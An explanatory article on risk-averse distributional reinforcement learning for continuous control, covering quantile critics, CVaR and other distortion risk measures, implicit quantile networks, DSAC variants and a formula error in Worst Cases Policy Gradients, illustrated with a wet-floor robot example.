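# Risk-averse continuous control with learned return distributions, compared with training against a disturbance adversary

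## Return distributions, risk measures and disturbance adversaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward over time. In continuous control, its actions are real numbers, such as the torque at each joint of a walking robot or the acceleration of a car. Most such agents maximise their average total reward. Risk-averse agents give extra weight to bad results. One family of them learns the whole probability distribution of the total reward that may follow an action, then chooses actions by the lower end of that distribution. A separate line of work prepares for the possibility that the physics will change after training. There the agent practises against a second agent that learns to disturb the system. Both approaches aim for controllers that rarely fail badly, but they define what can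 go wrong differently.

### Returns, actors and critics

At each time step the environment is in a state s, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward and a next state s′. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Rewards, transitions and the policy can all be random, which makes the return random too.

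Many continuous-control agents consist of two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates how much return an action will bring, and the actor, or policy network, takes in the state and outputs an action. Because an action such as a torque can take infinitely many values, the agent cannot compare the critic's estimates for every action, as it could with only five. Training instead passes the gradient of the critic's output back through the action into the actor's weights, so the actor learns to choose actions that raise that output, whatever it measures.

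In an ordinary agent, the critic estimates the mean return, usually written Q(s,a), and the actor is trained to increase it. A distributional critic estimates the whole return distribution, so the designer can choose which summary of it the actor should increase. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the critic learns as in any distributional method and only the actor's objective changes, from the mean to a risk measure.

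Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor in two ways. Action A, a brisk walk, returns 12 with probability 0.9 and −20, for a fall, with probability 0.1. Action B, a slow shuffle, always returns 6. The mean of A is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8, so a risk-neutral agent chooses A, even though it falls one time in ten. If B always returned 8.8, the agent would have no preference between them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, illustrates this indifference with a sure payoff of 100 and a coin flip between 0 and 200.

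### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary critics learn from Bellman's equation, by which the mean return of an action equals the mean immediate reward plus γ times the mean return from wherever the agent lands. The distributional version drops the averages:

Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Z(s′,a′)  (equality in distribution)

Z(s,a) is the random return after taking a in s and then following the policy, R(s,a) is the random reward, s′ is the random next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Equality in distribution means that the two sides have the same probabilities, though their values may differ on any single run. Discounting shrinks the distribution towards zero, and the reward shifts it. For example, if an action earns a reward of 2 and always leads to a state where the robot walks briskly, then with γ = 0.9 its return is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 − 0.9 ×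 20 = −16 with probability 0.1.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating this update converges to the true return distributions. Each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates of them to at most γ times its previous value. The distance used is the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two quantile functions. The choice of metric matters because the same update does not reliably shrink the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common way to compare distributions.

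The guarantee weakens once the policy improves while the critic learns. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which one action always returns 0 and the other returns 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The means differ by only ε, so a tiny error in the critic can change which action the agent chooses. The distribution that the critic passes back to earlier states then switches between a certain 0 and a gamble. This barely changes the mean, but the average of the worse half of outcomes switches between 0 and about −1, which makes it hard to estimate risk from the critic during training.

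A network also needs a finite way to represent a distribution. C51, the 2017 algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes a grid of possible returns in advance and learns a probability for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a network to output N return values, each with a fixed probability of 1/N, so the range of returns doesn't have to be guessed beforehand. These values estimate the quantile function F⁻¹(τ), which gives the return below which a fraction τ of outcomes falls, at the midpoints of N equal intervals of τ between 0 and 1. For action A, the quantile function is −20 up to τ = 0.1 and 12 above that.

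The number of slices limits what the critic can represent. With N = 4, the lowest midpoint is 0.125, and the network would represent the brisk walk as a certain return of 12. With N = 10, the lowest midpoint is 0.05, and one of the ten values is correctly −20.

Quantile regression fits each estimate to its quantile of the return distribution. Let u be the difference between a sampled return and the current estimate. The loss for quantile τ is τ·u when u is positive and (τ − 1)·u when u is negative, so each sample above the estimate raises it in proportion to τ, and each sample below lowers it in proportion to 1 − τ. If an estimate for action A is between −20 and 12, nine samples in ten are above it and one in ten is below, so the average change is proportional to 0.9τ − 0.1(1 − τ) = τ − 0.1. This is negative for τ = 0.05, so the estimate falls to −20, and positive for τ = 0.25, so the estimate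 rises to 12.

In practice, the targets are computed from the critic's own estimates because sampled returns are not available. Each target is the reward plus γ times one of the critic's quantile estimates for the next state and action, and the loss sums over all pairs of current and target quantiles.

The plain loss has a kink at zero, and its gradient stays the same size however small the error is. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks, so they replaced the absolute error with the Huber loss, which is ½u² for errors u of size up to a threshold κ and κ(|u| − ½κ) beyond it. The weights τ and 1 − τ are unchanged. The smoothing slightly biases the estimates. With κ = 1, the estimated 0.05-quantile of the brisk walk settles near −19.5 instead of −20.

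### Distortion risk measures

Once the critic holds a quantile function, the agent needs a rule that turns it into a single number. A distortion function g maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself without ever decreasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The corresponding distortion risk measure is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dg(τ).

To calculate the measure, we sort the outcomes from worst to best, divide them into thin slices, and weight each slice by how much g rises across it. If g(τ) = τ, every slice counts equally and the result is the mean. Where g has a slope above 1, outcomes get more weight than their probability. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the economist Yaari, whose 1987 theory of choice reweights probabilities, whereas the classical theory transforms the value of the outcomes.

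For the robot on the wet floor, the choice between A and B depends only on g(0.1). The worst tenth of A's outcomes is the fall, so A is worth −20·g(0.1) + 12·(1 − g(0.1)) = 12 − 32·g(0.1). B is worth 6 under every g. An agent therefore shuffles whenever g(0.1) exceeds 0.1875, that is, when it treats a one-in-ten chance of falling as nearly one in five or more.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DSAC*, use three distortion functions that recur throughout this literature. The first belongs to conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β, the average return over the worst fraction β of outcomes:

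g(τ) = min(τ/β, 1).

CVaR at level β weights each outcome in the worst fraction β by 1/β times its probability and ignores the rest. At β = 0.25, the worst quarter of A's outcomes consists of the fall (0.1) and some successful crossings (0.15), so CVaR is (−2 + 1.8)/0.25 = −0.8. For β of 0.1 or more, CVaR is 12 − 3.2/β, which drops below 6 once β is under about 0.53. At β = 0.1 it is −20 regardless of the return from successful crossings, so an agent at that level would still shuffle even if a brisk walk gave a return of 1,000 instead of 12. CVaR is also harder to estimate at small β, because only a fraction β of the data bears on the estimate.

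The second function comes from insurance pricing and carries the name of its author, Wang:

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + λ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A positive λ means risk aversion and a negative one risk seeking. Wang's measure never discards an outcome. It shifts weight smoothly from the good end to the bad end, and even the best results keep a little. With λ = 0.75, g(0.1) is about 0.30 and the brisk walk is worth about 2.5. Ma and colleagues call this measure the softer one, and the difference matters for learning, because an actor that raises a Wang value still gains something from making good outcomes better.

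The third is cumulative probability weighting (CPW), from the psychology of human choice:

g(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η).

With the usual η = 0.71, it gives the worst and best returns more weight than their probabilities warrant, and those in the middle less. It is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking overall.

| Measure | Weight on worst tenth of outcomes | Weight on best tenth | Value of A | Better action |
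|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.8 | A |
| CVaR, β = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.8 | B |
| CVaR, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | −20 | B |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.5 | B |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 6.7 | A |

Some risk measures do not take this form. Ma and colleagues also use the mean minus a multiple of the downside semideviation, which is the root mean square of the shortfalls below the mean. With a multiple of 1, the brisk walk scores about −0.3.

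Conventions differ between papers, so measures with the same name can behave in opposite ways. The 2018 paper on implicit quantile networks applies its functions to the fraction τ that the agent samples, which amounts to using the inverse of g. Wang's measure is then risk-averse for negative parameters. The CPW formula with 0.71 then shrinks both tails, as Dabney and colleagues themselves observe, and the brisk walk would be worth about 10.5 instead of 6.7. The table of measures in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the convention used here, with positive λ for risk aversion.

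Computing any of these from a quantile critic takes little extra work. The agent can weight the critic's quantiles by the slope of g, or it can sample more quantile fractions where that slope is larger. For CVaR at 0.25, it averages the quantiles with τ between 0 and 0.25.

The critic learns the full distribution, even though the actor wants only one number, because CVaR does not obey an equation as simple as Bellman's. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where the robot will walk briskly or to one where it will shuffle, and ignore discounting and rewards on the way. The mean return is 7.4, halfway between the branch means of 8.8 and 6. The branches' CVaR values at 0.25 are −0.8 and 6, with a midpoint of 2.6, but the CVaR of the mixture is 0.8, because falls make up a smaller part of its worst quarter and the shuffle's certain return of 6 makes up the rest. An agent that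 stored only each state's CVaR could not calculate this figure.

### Randomness and ignorance

The return distribution describes the randomness in an agent's interaction with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about the environment itself. Bellemare and colleagues stress this distinction, and both papers by Dabney and colleagues also draw it, using the terms intrinsic and parametric uncertainty. A robot that has walked briskly five times without a fall, which happens with probability 0.59, has no data about falls. Its critic will move towards predicting a guaranteed return of 12, and even a risk-averse actor that relies on this critic will walk briskly. The agents discussed here act only on intrinsic uncertainty. Some methods do represent parametric uncertainty, for example by keeping a probability distribution over value estimates, but a quantile critic does not.

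A change in physics after training counts as ignorance. If someone waxes the floor and the chance of a fall rises to 0.3, the true mean of A drops to 2.4, but the critic's quantiles don't change. A CVaR agent that had settled on B is unharmed, but it chose B because of the falls it saw in training, not because it predicted the wax. It is protected only if the new danger affects the option it already avoids.

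### Adversaries and the price of caution

Training against a disturbance adversary addresses changed physics head on. The agent that does the task, the protagonist, maximises its mean return while a second agent, with limited forces at its disposal, minimises it:

max over protagonist policies, min over adversary policies, of E[return].

If the adversary can shove the robot hard enough on the wet floor to raise the chance of a fall to at most 0.25, it will shove that hard against a brisk walk. The walk's mean return then falls to 12 − 32 × 0.25 = 4, so the protagonist learns to shuffle even though it judges actions by their mean return. If the adversary can raise the chance only to 0.15, the brisk walk has a mean return of 7.2 and the protagonist keeps walking. The limit on the adversary thus controls how cautious the protagonist is, as β does for CVaR. In practice both sides are neural networks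 that learn in alternation, and the adversary is not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance within its limits. Rawat accordingly treats robust methods, which hedge against a wrong model, separately from distributional ones, though CVaR can also be written as a worst case over a limited adversary.

Either kind of protection can lead to conservatism, which is the return or task success that a policy gives up under the physics it trained on (the nominal dynamics), or under mild changes to them, to guard against bad cases. The most direct measure is lost nominal return, which is the mean return of a well-trained risk-neutral policy minus that of the cautious policy, both under the nominal dynamics. For the shuffling robot, this is 8.8 − 6 = 2.8. The loss shrinks to 1.2 when the fall probability is 0.15 and disappears at 0.1875, and on the waxed floor shuffling earns 3.6 more. The same policy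 can therefore seem too cautious or sensible depending on the test condition, so a fair comparison needs a range of conditions.

The other common measure is the number of unfinished tasks. A robot that stands still never falls, so its return may look respectable if the reward penalises falls heavily and delay only lightly. Ma and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal past a danger zone. Their agent with CVaR at 0.1 lost a great deal of average return and failed to complete the navigation within the training time. They attributed the failure largely to exploration, because an objective that ignores good outcomes gives the agent little reason to look for them. Part of the apparent conservatism may therefore come from a policy that never learned the task, which calls for a different remedy from excessive caution.

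Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Every minute counts*, trained a distributional agent to set the power output of a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm minute by minute, in a simulator built on real data from the farm and the Belgian grid. The farm earns money by cutting output when the grid has a surplus, but pays a penalty if it cuts so much that the surplus becomes a shortage. Risk-averse versions of the agent, including ones trained on CVaR, reduced such overshoots by 16 to 27 per cent, with cost savings similar to those of the risk-neutral version. Because overshooting lost money, avoiding it gave up little of the savings. The result may not carry over to tasks where acting faster is less safe.

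### Two algorithms called DSAC

Two algorithms with different purposes share the name distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC). Both first appeared in 2020, have lead authors at Tsinghua University, and extend soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard continuous-control algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration.

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) designed the algorithm in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* to reduce overestimation. An agent that picks the highest-rated action tends to pick one the critic has overrated, and the inflated value then feeds into later estimates. Their critic learns a Gaussian distribution of returns and makes smaller updates to the mean when the variance is high, so noisy returns move the estimate less. The actor maximises the mean return plus the randomness bonus. This DSAC is risk-neutral, and so is its successor DSAC-T, which Duan, Wang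 and colleagues (2023) designed in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* for steadier training and less sensitivity to reward scale.

The DSAC of Ma and colleagues learns quantiles, and its actor can maximise the mean or any of the risk measures above. Ma and colleagues call the risk-sensitive version RDSAC, but other papers often do not make this distinction. For example, *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) lists their algorithm as "DSAC" among its baselines.

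Putting a CVaR objective on top of the Gaussian critic would not make the two equivalent. A normal distribution fitted to the brisk walk has mean 8.8 and standard deviation 9.6. Its CVaR at 0.25 (the mean of the worst quarter of returns) is about −3.4, below the true value of −0.8, but its CVaR at 0.1 is about −8, far above the true value of −20.

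## Implicit quantile networks and the step to continuous actions

A critic with ten fixed quantiles can represent the brisk walk's one-in-ten fall, but it would miss a fall that happens once in fifty crossings, because its lowest quantile is at τ = 0.05. In 2018 Dabney and colleagues replaced the fixed grid with an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the fraction τ as an input alongside the state and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. The agent can query it at any τ, however small. Its accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training, not on a preset number of outputs.

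### From a random fraction to a quantile

IQN was built for Atari video games, where the state is a screen image and the agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. One pass through the network has five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a list of features.
2. The program draws τ at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. It computes 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. A trained layer turns these into a second list, as long as the list of image features.
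4. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
5. The remaining layers map the product to one number per action, which is the estimated τ-quantile of that action's return.

The cosines give the network features that change both slowly and quickly with τ, which helps it represent sudden jumps such as the jump from −20 to 12 in the brisk walk. A plain linear encoding of τ did not perform well enough. The multiplication forces the image and the fraction to interact early, since only one hidden layer follows it.

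Training uses the same pairwise Huber quantile loss as the fixed-grid critic, but with random fractions. For a recorded step from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, the program draws N fractions τᵢ for the current state and N′ fractions τ′ⱼ for the next one, and computes every error

δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z_τ′ⱼ(s′, a*) − Z_τᵢ(s, a),

where a* is the action the agent would choose in s′.

With a single pair of samples per update, the agent eventually scored about three times as high as DQN, the standard Atari agent that learns only mean returns. Dabney and colleagues had expected it to do little better than DQN. More samples mainly sped up early learning, and eight of each gave most of the benefit. Across 57 games, the risk-neutral version reached a median score of 218 per cent of a human player's, compared with 193 per cent for the fixed-grid quantile agent and 230 per cent for Rainbow, an agent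 that combined many separate improvements.

### Risk measures by distorted sampling

The average of the network's output over uniformly drawn τ is the mean return. To get a distortion risk measure instead, the agent only has to draw τ differently. It draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets τ = g⁻¹(u), where g is the distortion function. Substituting u = g(τ) gives

E[F⁻¹(g⁻¹(u))] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dg(τ) = ρ(Z).

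For CVaR, g(τ) = τ/β up to β, so g⁻¹(u) = βu and τ is uniform between 0 and β:

E[F⁻¹(βu)] = (1/β) ∫₀^β F⁻¹(τ) dτ = CVaR at level β.

An unweighted average of the sampled quantiles therefore estimates the risk measure. At β = 0.25, four in ten draws for the brisk walk land below 0.1 and give −20, and the other six in ten give 12. The average is −0.8, the value found earlier.

The agent used 32 draws per decision, so the estimate for the brisk walk has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Even so, an agent with a perfect network would wrongly prefer the brisk walk to the shuffle's certain 6 in only about three decisions in a thousand.

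The distortion affects only the choice of actions, both during play and when the agent picks a* for the training targets. The fractions τᵢ and τ′ⱼ in the loss are still sampled uniformly, so the network learns the whole distribution of returns that follow from these cautious choices.

### Risk-averse play on Atari

Dabney and colleagues tried distorted sampling on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. They changed only the quantity the agent maximised, and reported ordinary average scores.

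On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse settings clearly beat the risk-neutral agent. The more cautious one, CVaR at 0.1, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. Cumulative probability weighting made almost no difference. A risk-seeking Wang measure (λ = −1.5 in the convention used here) never helped and did significantly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three games.

A risk-averse agent can achieve a higher average score than one trained to maximise the average. This could not happen if the risk-neutral agent learned perfectly and training and testing used the same measure of success, so the gains must come from imperfect learning or from a difference between the two measures. Dabney and colleagues suggested that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games, but they left the question open. The measures also differ, because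 training discounts later rewards while the reported scores count them in full, which favours agents that survive longer.

These 2018 results are weak evidence about the effects of caution. Average scores do not show whether very bad games became rarer, and the rules of the games did not change after training.

### Replacing the list of actions with an actor

IQN has one output per action, and the agent compares them all. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so this takes little compute. A robot with six joints and five torque settings per joint has 15,625 possible actions, and drawing 32 quantile samples for each would produce half a million numbers per decision. With 17 joints, there are about 760 billion possible actions. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, give this as the reason that selecting actions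 by sampling quantiles does not extend to continuous control.

In an actor-critic version, the action becomes an input to the critic, next to the state and τ. Write the actor as a = π_θ(s), where θ stands for its weights. For CVaR, the actor should increase

J(θ) = average over states s of (1/K) Σₖ Z_τₖ(s, π_θ(s)), with each τₖ drawn uniformly between 0 and β.

The draws do not depend on the action, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. By the chain rule,

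∇_θ J = average over s of ∇_θ π_θ(s) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇_a Z_τₖ(s, a), evaluated at a = π_θ(s).

The term ∇_a Z_τ is the slope of one quantile with respect to the action, for example how much the 0.05-quantile of the return would rise if a knee motor pushed slightly harder. The program averages these slopes over the selected quantiles, and multiplying by ∇_θ π_θ(s) converts the average into a change in the actor's weights. Switching to another distortion risk measure changes only the distribution of τₖ. With a fixed grid of N quantiles, the program averages the slopes of the lowest βN. With a Gaussian critic, a formula in the critic's mean and standard deviation replaces the average.

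Bruninx and colleagues used this method, with a quantile critic, for their wind farm. Choi and colleagues build on the quantile soft actor-critic of Ma and colleagues. They also give both networks β as an input, so a user can adjust the robot's caution without retraining it.

The deterministic policy gradient theorem (Silver et al., 2014) justifies this update in the risk-neutral case. It shows that the same product of gradients, averaged over the states that the policy visits, points in the direction that raises the mean return fastest. The theorem does not apply directly when CVaR replaces the mean. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, Luo and Delage (2026) describe an update of the same form for a risk-adjusted value with its own Bellman equation, but warn that computing such a value from a learned return distribution may give the wrong answer.

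Actors that choose partly at random raise another problem. If the risk measure covers the policy's own randomness, it counts exploration as risk and can discourage it. This matters for soft actor-critic methods, whose critics learn from next actions sampled from the policy.

### Correct values, wrong slopes

The actor never uses the critic's values directly. It uses only their slopes, and a critic can have perfect values with misleading slopes.

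Suppose the robot on the wet floor can choose any speed a from 0 (the shuffle) to 1 (the brisk walk). A successful crossing returns 6 + 6a, a fall returns −20, and the chance of a fall is 0.1a. CVaR at 0.25 is then 6 − 4.4a − 2.4a². At full speed, CVaR is −0.8 and its slope is −9.2, so the robot should slow down.

Suppose a critic has 20 quantiles, all exactly right. At full speed, the five in the worst quarter have values of −20, −20, 12, 12 and 12, and their average of −0.8 is also exactly right. The return from a fall does not depend on speed, but the return from a success rises by 6 per unit of speed, so the five slopes are 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6. The average slope is +3.6, so the update makes the robot walk faster.

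Slowing down helps mainly by turning some falls into successes, which moves the quantile function's step between −20 and 12 to a lower τ. The critic does not capture this benefit because none of the five quantiles is at the step.

An IQN critic has a milder version of the problem. Its network smooths the step into a steep ramp, and only draws that land on the ramp provide a signal to slow down. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, each draw between 0 and 0.25 has a 4 per cent chance of landing on it, and about 27 per cent of updates with 32 draws miss it. Averaging over many states helps, and most robots have smoother returns than this one, but an abrupt failure such as a fall produces this kind of gap.

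Experiments show that poor slopes are a practical problem even without CVaR. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, froze a randomly initialised actor on a simulated pendulum and trained only its critic. For comparison, they computed the true slopes with a differentiable copy of the physics. The critic, trained in the usual way to predict returns, completely failed to predict the slopes.

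They also proved that the error in the actor's gradient is at most L/(1 − γ) times the average error in the critic's slopes, where L limits how strongly the actor's output responds to its weights. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method, MAGE, learns a differentiable model of the physics and trains the critic to match slopes as well as values. On a set of simulated control tasks, it learned at least as fast as the three methods they compared it with, though it took about twice as long to train as the same agent without slope matching. The ordinary agents still learned reasonable policies from inaccurate slopes, which surprised them both. Inaccurate slopes do seem to waste data, though.

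### Learning a distribution of slopes

MAGE learns one slope for each state and action, but when returns are random, the slopes are random too. For example, pushing harder may raise the return on a dry floor but lower it on a wet one. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, January 2026) extends the idea to the joint distribution of returns and slopes.

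The critic takes random noise as an extra input and outputs a sampled return. Differentiating that return with respect to the action gives a matching sampled slope. A second network generates possible next states and rewards for building the training targets. The target slope is the action's effect on the immediate reward plus its discounted effect on later returns through the next state.

Training then reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between predicted and target samples. MMD is a distance that compares how similar samples are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets. One version uses plain MMD, and another searches for the direction along which the sets differ most.

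Debes and Tuytelaars proved that repeated updates converge if γκ is below 1, where κ grows with how strongly the physics and the policy amplify small changes. If the physics itself is very sensitive, as is likely for a robot close to falling, only a smaller γ can bring γκ below 1, and this makes the agent more short-sighted.

The first test was a small game in which a point mass has 25 steps to find a reward hidden at one of several locations. More locations make the return less predictable. Both new versions consistently beat the other methods as the number of locations grew, while MAGE had no clear advantage over critics that did not use slopes.

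They then compared the new method with MAGE, an IQN critic, a critic trained with MMD but without slopes, and a version of TD3, a common risk-neutral agent. They used six standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten training runs per method. Without added noise, the new method only matched the others. They also tested the methods with everything the agent observed multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, fixed for each episode, and separately with random noise added to positions and velocities. Under each kind of noise, the new method beat all competitors on three of the six tasks. With the random scaling, its advantage was clearest on the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, while MAGE's performance dropped severely on the Humanoid and the two-legged Walker.

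The extra training time depends on the version. On the Humanoid task, 1,000 training iterations took 62.5 seconds with the directional search and 40.0 seconds with plain MMD, compared with 35.7 for IQN and 31.3 for MAGE.

These results support learning slopes as a distribution when the environment is noisy, but they do not test risk aversion, because the actor maximises the mean. The noise was also part of the task during learning rather than introduced afterwards. A CVaR version seems possible because each sampled slope comes with its return, so the actor could average the slopes that belong to the worst returns. However, with the ten samples Debes and Tuytelaars used, CVaR at 0.1 would be calculated from a single slope.

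### How little of the distribution trains a cautious actor

Small values of β are also a problem for other CVaR methods. A common alternative to a distributional critic runs a batch of whole episodes and updates the policy from the worst ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the effective sample size as the tail fraction times the number of episodes, so 1,000 episodes at β = 0.05 count as only 50. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out that successful episodes contribute nothing to the policy update, and that the gradient vanishes if the worst episodes all have the same return.

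A quantile critic avoids part of this waste because every recorded step trains it, and the agent can draw any number of fractions below β. But extra draws only query the same network again, so they add no data about rare failures.

The gradient can also vanish again. With β = 0.1 and the robot at full speed, every selected quantile is −20 and has a slope of 0, so the actor's gradient is zero, although slowing down slightly would raise CVaR at a rate of 32 per unit of speed.

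Several remedies exist for the episode-based methods. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all episodes but caps their returns at the β-quantile of the return under the policy with the best CVaR. In the wet-floor example with β = 0.25, that policy is the shuffle and the cap is 6. The brisk walk then scores 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4, so the shuffle scores higher, but successful crossings still count. The agent does not know the right cap in advance, though. Luo and Delage instead add a second objective, the average of the quantiles below β, which has the same value as CVaR but lets the agent learn from every episode. In their experiments, this substantially improved on the plain CVaR gradient.

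Wang's measure is a simpler option for an actor with a quantile critic. At λ = 0.75, about 70 per cent of the draws for the brisk walk come from successful crossings. Those draws restore a gradient, but it may be wrong. If no draw lands on the step between falling and succeeding, the update still makes the robot walk faster.

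## Worst cases policy gradients in faster and denser traffic

If returns are normally distributed, a critic can calculate CVaR at every level from just the mean and variance of each action's return. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2020; first appeared November 2019), Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov built an agent on this assumption and trained it to drive in simulated traffic. They then changed the speed and density of the traffic and tested the agent again, so the results are direct evidence of whether caution helps when the dynamics change.

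### A critic with two outputs

The critic takes in a state and an action and outputs the mean Q and the variance V of a normal, or Gaussian, distribution of returns. The mean learns from Bellman's equation as usual. The variance has a recursion of its own, which follows from writing V as the average of the squared return minus Q²:

V(s,a) = r² + 2γr·E[Q(s′,a′)] + γ²·E[V(s′,a′) + Q(s′,a′)²] − Q(s,a)²

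The averages run over the next state s′ and the next action a′. If the state and action fix the reward r, most of the terms cancel:

V(s,a) = γ²·(E[V(s′,a′)] + Var[Q(s′,a′)])

The first term is the variance from randomness after the next step, and the second is the variance from uncertainty about where that step leads. In the earlier example, an action leads with equal chance to the brisk walk (mean 8.8, variance 92) or the shuffle (mean 6, variance 0). Without discounting, the average variance of the two branches is 46 and the gap between their means adds 2, for a total variance of 48. The agent then calculates CVaR from the mean and variance.

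The critic's loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between its current estimate and the target. For two normal distributions in one dimension this is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

When the critic trains on single recorded steps, this loss can make it underestimate risk, because the loss averages standard deviations where the recursion calls for averaging variances. In the example, a step that leads to the brisk walk gives a variance target of 8.8² + 92 − 7.4², or about 115, and a step that leads to the shuffle gives 6² − 7.4², or about −19. The two average to the correct 48, but a negative variance has no standard deviation. If the program replaces the negative variance with zero, the two standard deviations are 10.7 and 0, and the loss pulls σ towards their average of about 5.4, while the true σ is 6.9.

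### From two moments to a cautious action

To find CVaR at level β for a normal distribution, write the return as μ + σX, where X is a standard normal variable. The worst fraction β of outcomes are those where X lies below Φ⁻¹(β). Let φ be the standard normal density. Its derivative is −xφ(x), so the average of X below that cutoff is −φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β, and

CVaR at level β = μ − σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β.

The actor therefore maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0 at β = 1 and grows without limit as β approaches 0. The actor receives the gradient of the critic's mean with respect to the action, minus the same multiple of the gradient of the critic's standard deviation.

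The actor also takes the risk level, which Tang and colleagues call α, as an input, and training covers many values of it.

A Gaussian critic avoids one failure of quantile critics, whose slopes can make the wet-floor robot speed up even when their values are exactly right. The Gaussian critic's variance reflects the growing chance of a fall even when no individual quantile changes. At full speed, with an exact mean and variance, the slope is 2.2 for the mean and 6.1 for the standard deviation. CVaR at 0.25 is the mean minus 1.27 standard deviations, so its slope is −5.5 and the robot slows down.

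The theory behind the method is weaker than the derivation suggests. A theorem that Tang and colleagues offer to support it assumes deterministic transitions, but much of the danger in traffic comes from not knowing what other drivers will do next.

### The printed formula

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* multiplies the standard deviation by φ(α)/Φ(α), but the Gaussian CVaR derived above needs φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. With the printed ratio, the formula gives the average of a normal variable over all values below a cutoff α standard deviations above its mean. It therefore uses α to set the cutoff directly, rather than as the fraction of outcomes to average.

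| α | Printed multiple | Correct multiple | CVaR level that the printed multiple gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.84 |

Taken literally, the formula gives CVaR at level Φ(α), which lies between 0.5 and 0.84 for every allowed α. The most cautious setting would average over the worse half of outcomes, and the setting meant to be risk-neutral would still be slightly cautious. For the brisk walk at α = 0.1, the printed formula gives 1.7, while the correct one gives −8. At α = 1, the printed formula gives 6.04, so the robot would barely prefer walking to the shuffle's certain 6.

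The paper does not show whether the code contains the slip too. If it doesn't, the driving results are for the stated levels. If it does, they are for much milder caution, and "α = 0.02" means roughly CVaR at 0.51. The behaviour of the trained cars doesn't show which is the case, because how cautious a given multiple of σ makes them depends on the critic's estimates of σ.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) build on the method in *WCSAC* and print the correct expression, α⁻¹φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), although they cite Tang and colleagues for the closed-form CVaR as well as for the variance recursion and the simplified loss. Their worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) applies the expression to a separate cost signal that counts unsafe events. Because high costs are bad, the term is added to the mean instead of subtracted. *TRC* (2023), another method for limiting such costs, also has the correct form. *GIN*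 (2022), a method for autonomous driving, has a different expression, α⁻¹φ(Φ(α)), which at α = 0.1 would give 3.4, about twice the correct value. Anyone who reimplements these agents should derive the multiple afresh and check that it equals zero at α = 1.

### Left turns and merges

Tang and colleagues trained their cars to turn left and to merge. They ran 100 trials per condition, both in traffic like that used in training and in traffic with a different speed and density. One comparison agent was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method that maximises the mean return.

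In the left-turn task, the policy at low α completed every turn without a collision, including under the shifted conditions, so its caution did not stop it from finishing. With no crashes in 100 trials, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The left-turn result is the best support for the paper's conclusion that risk-averse policies generalise significantly better than other reinforcement learning approaches to very different simulation settings.

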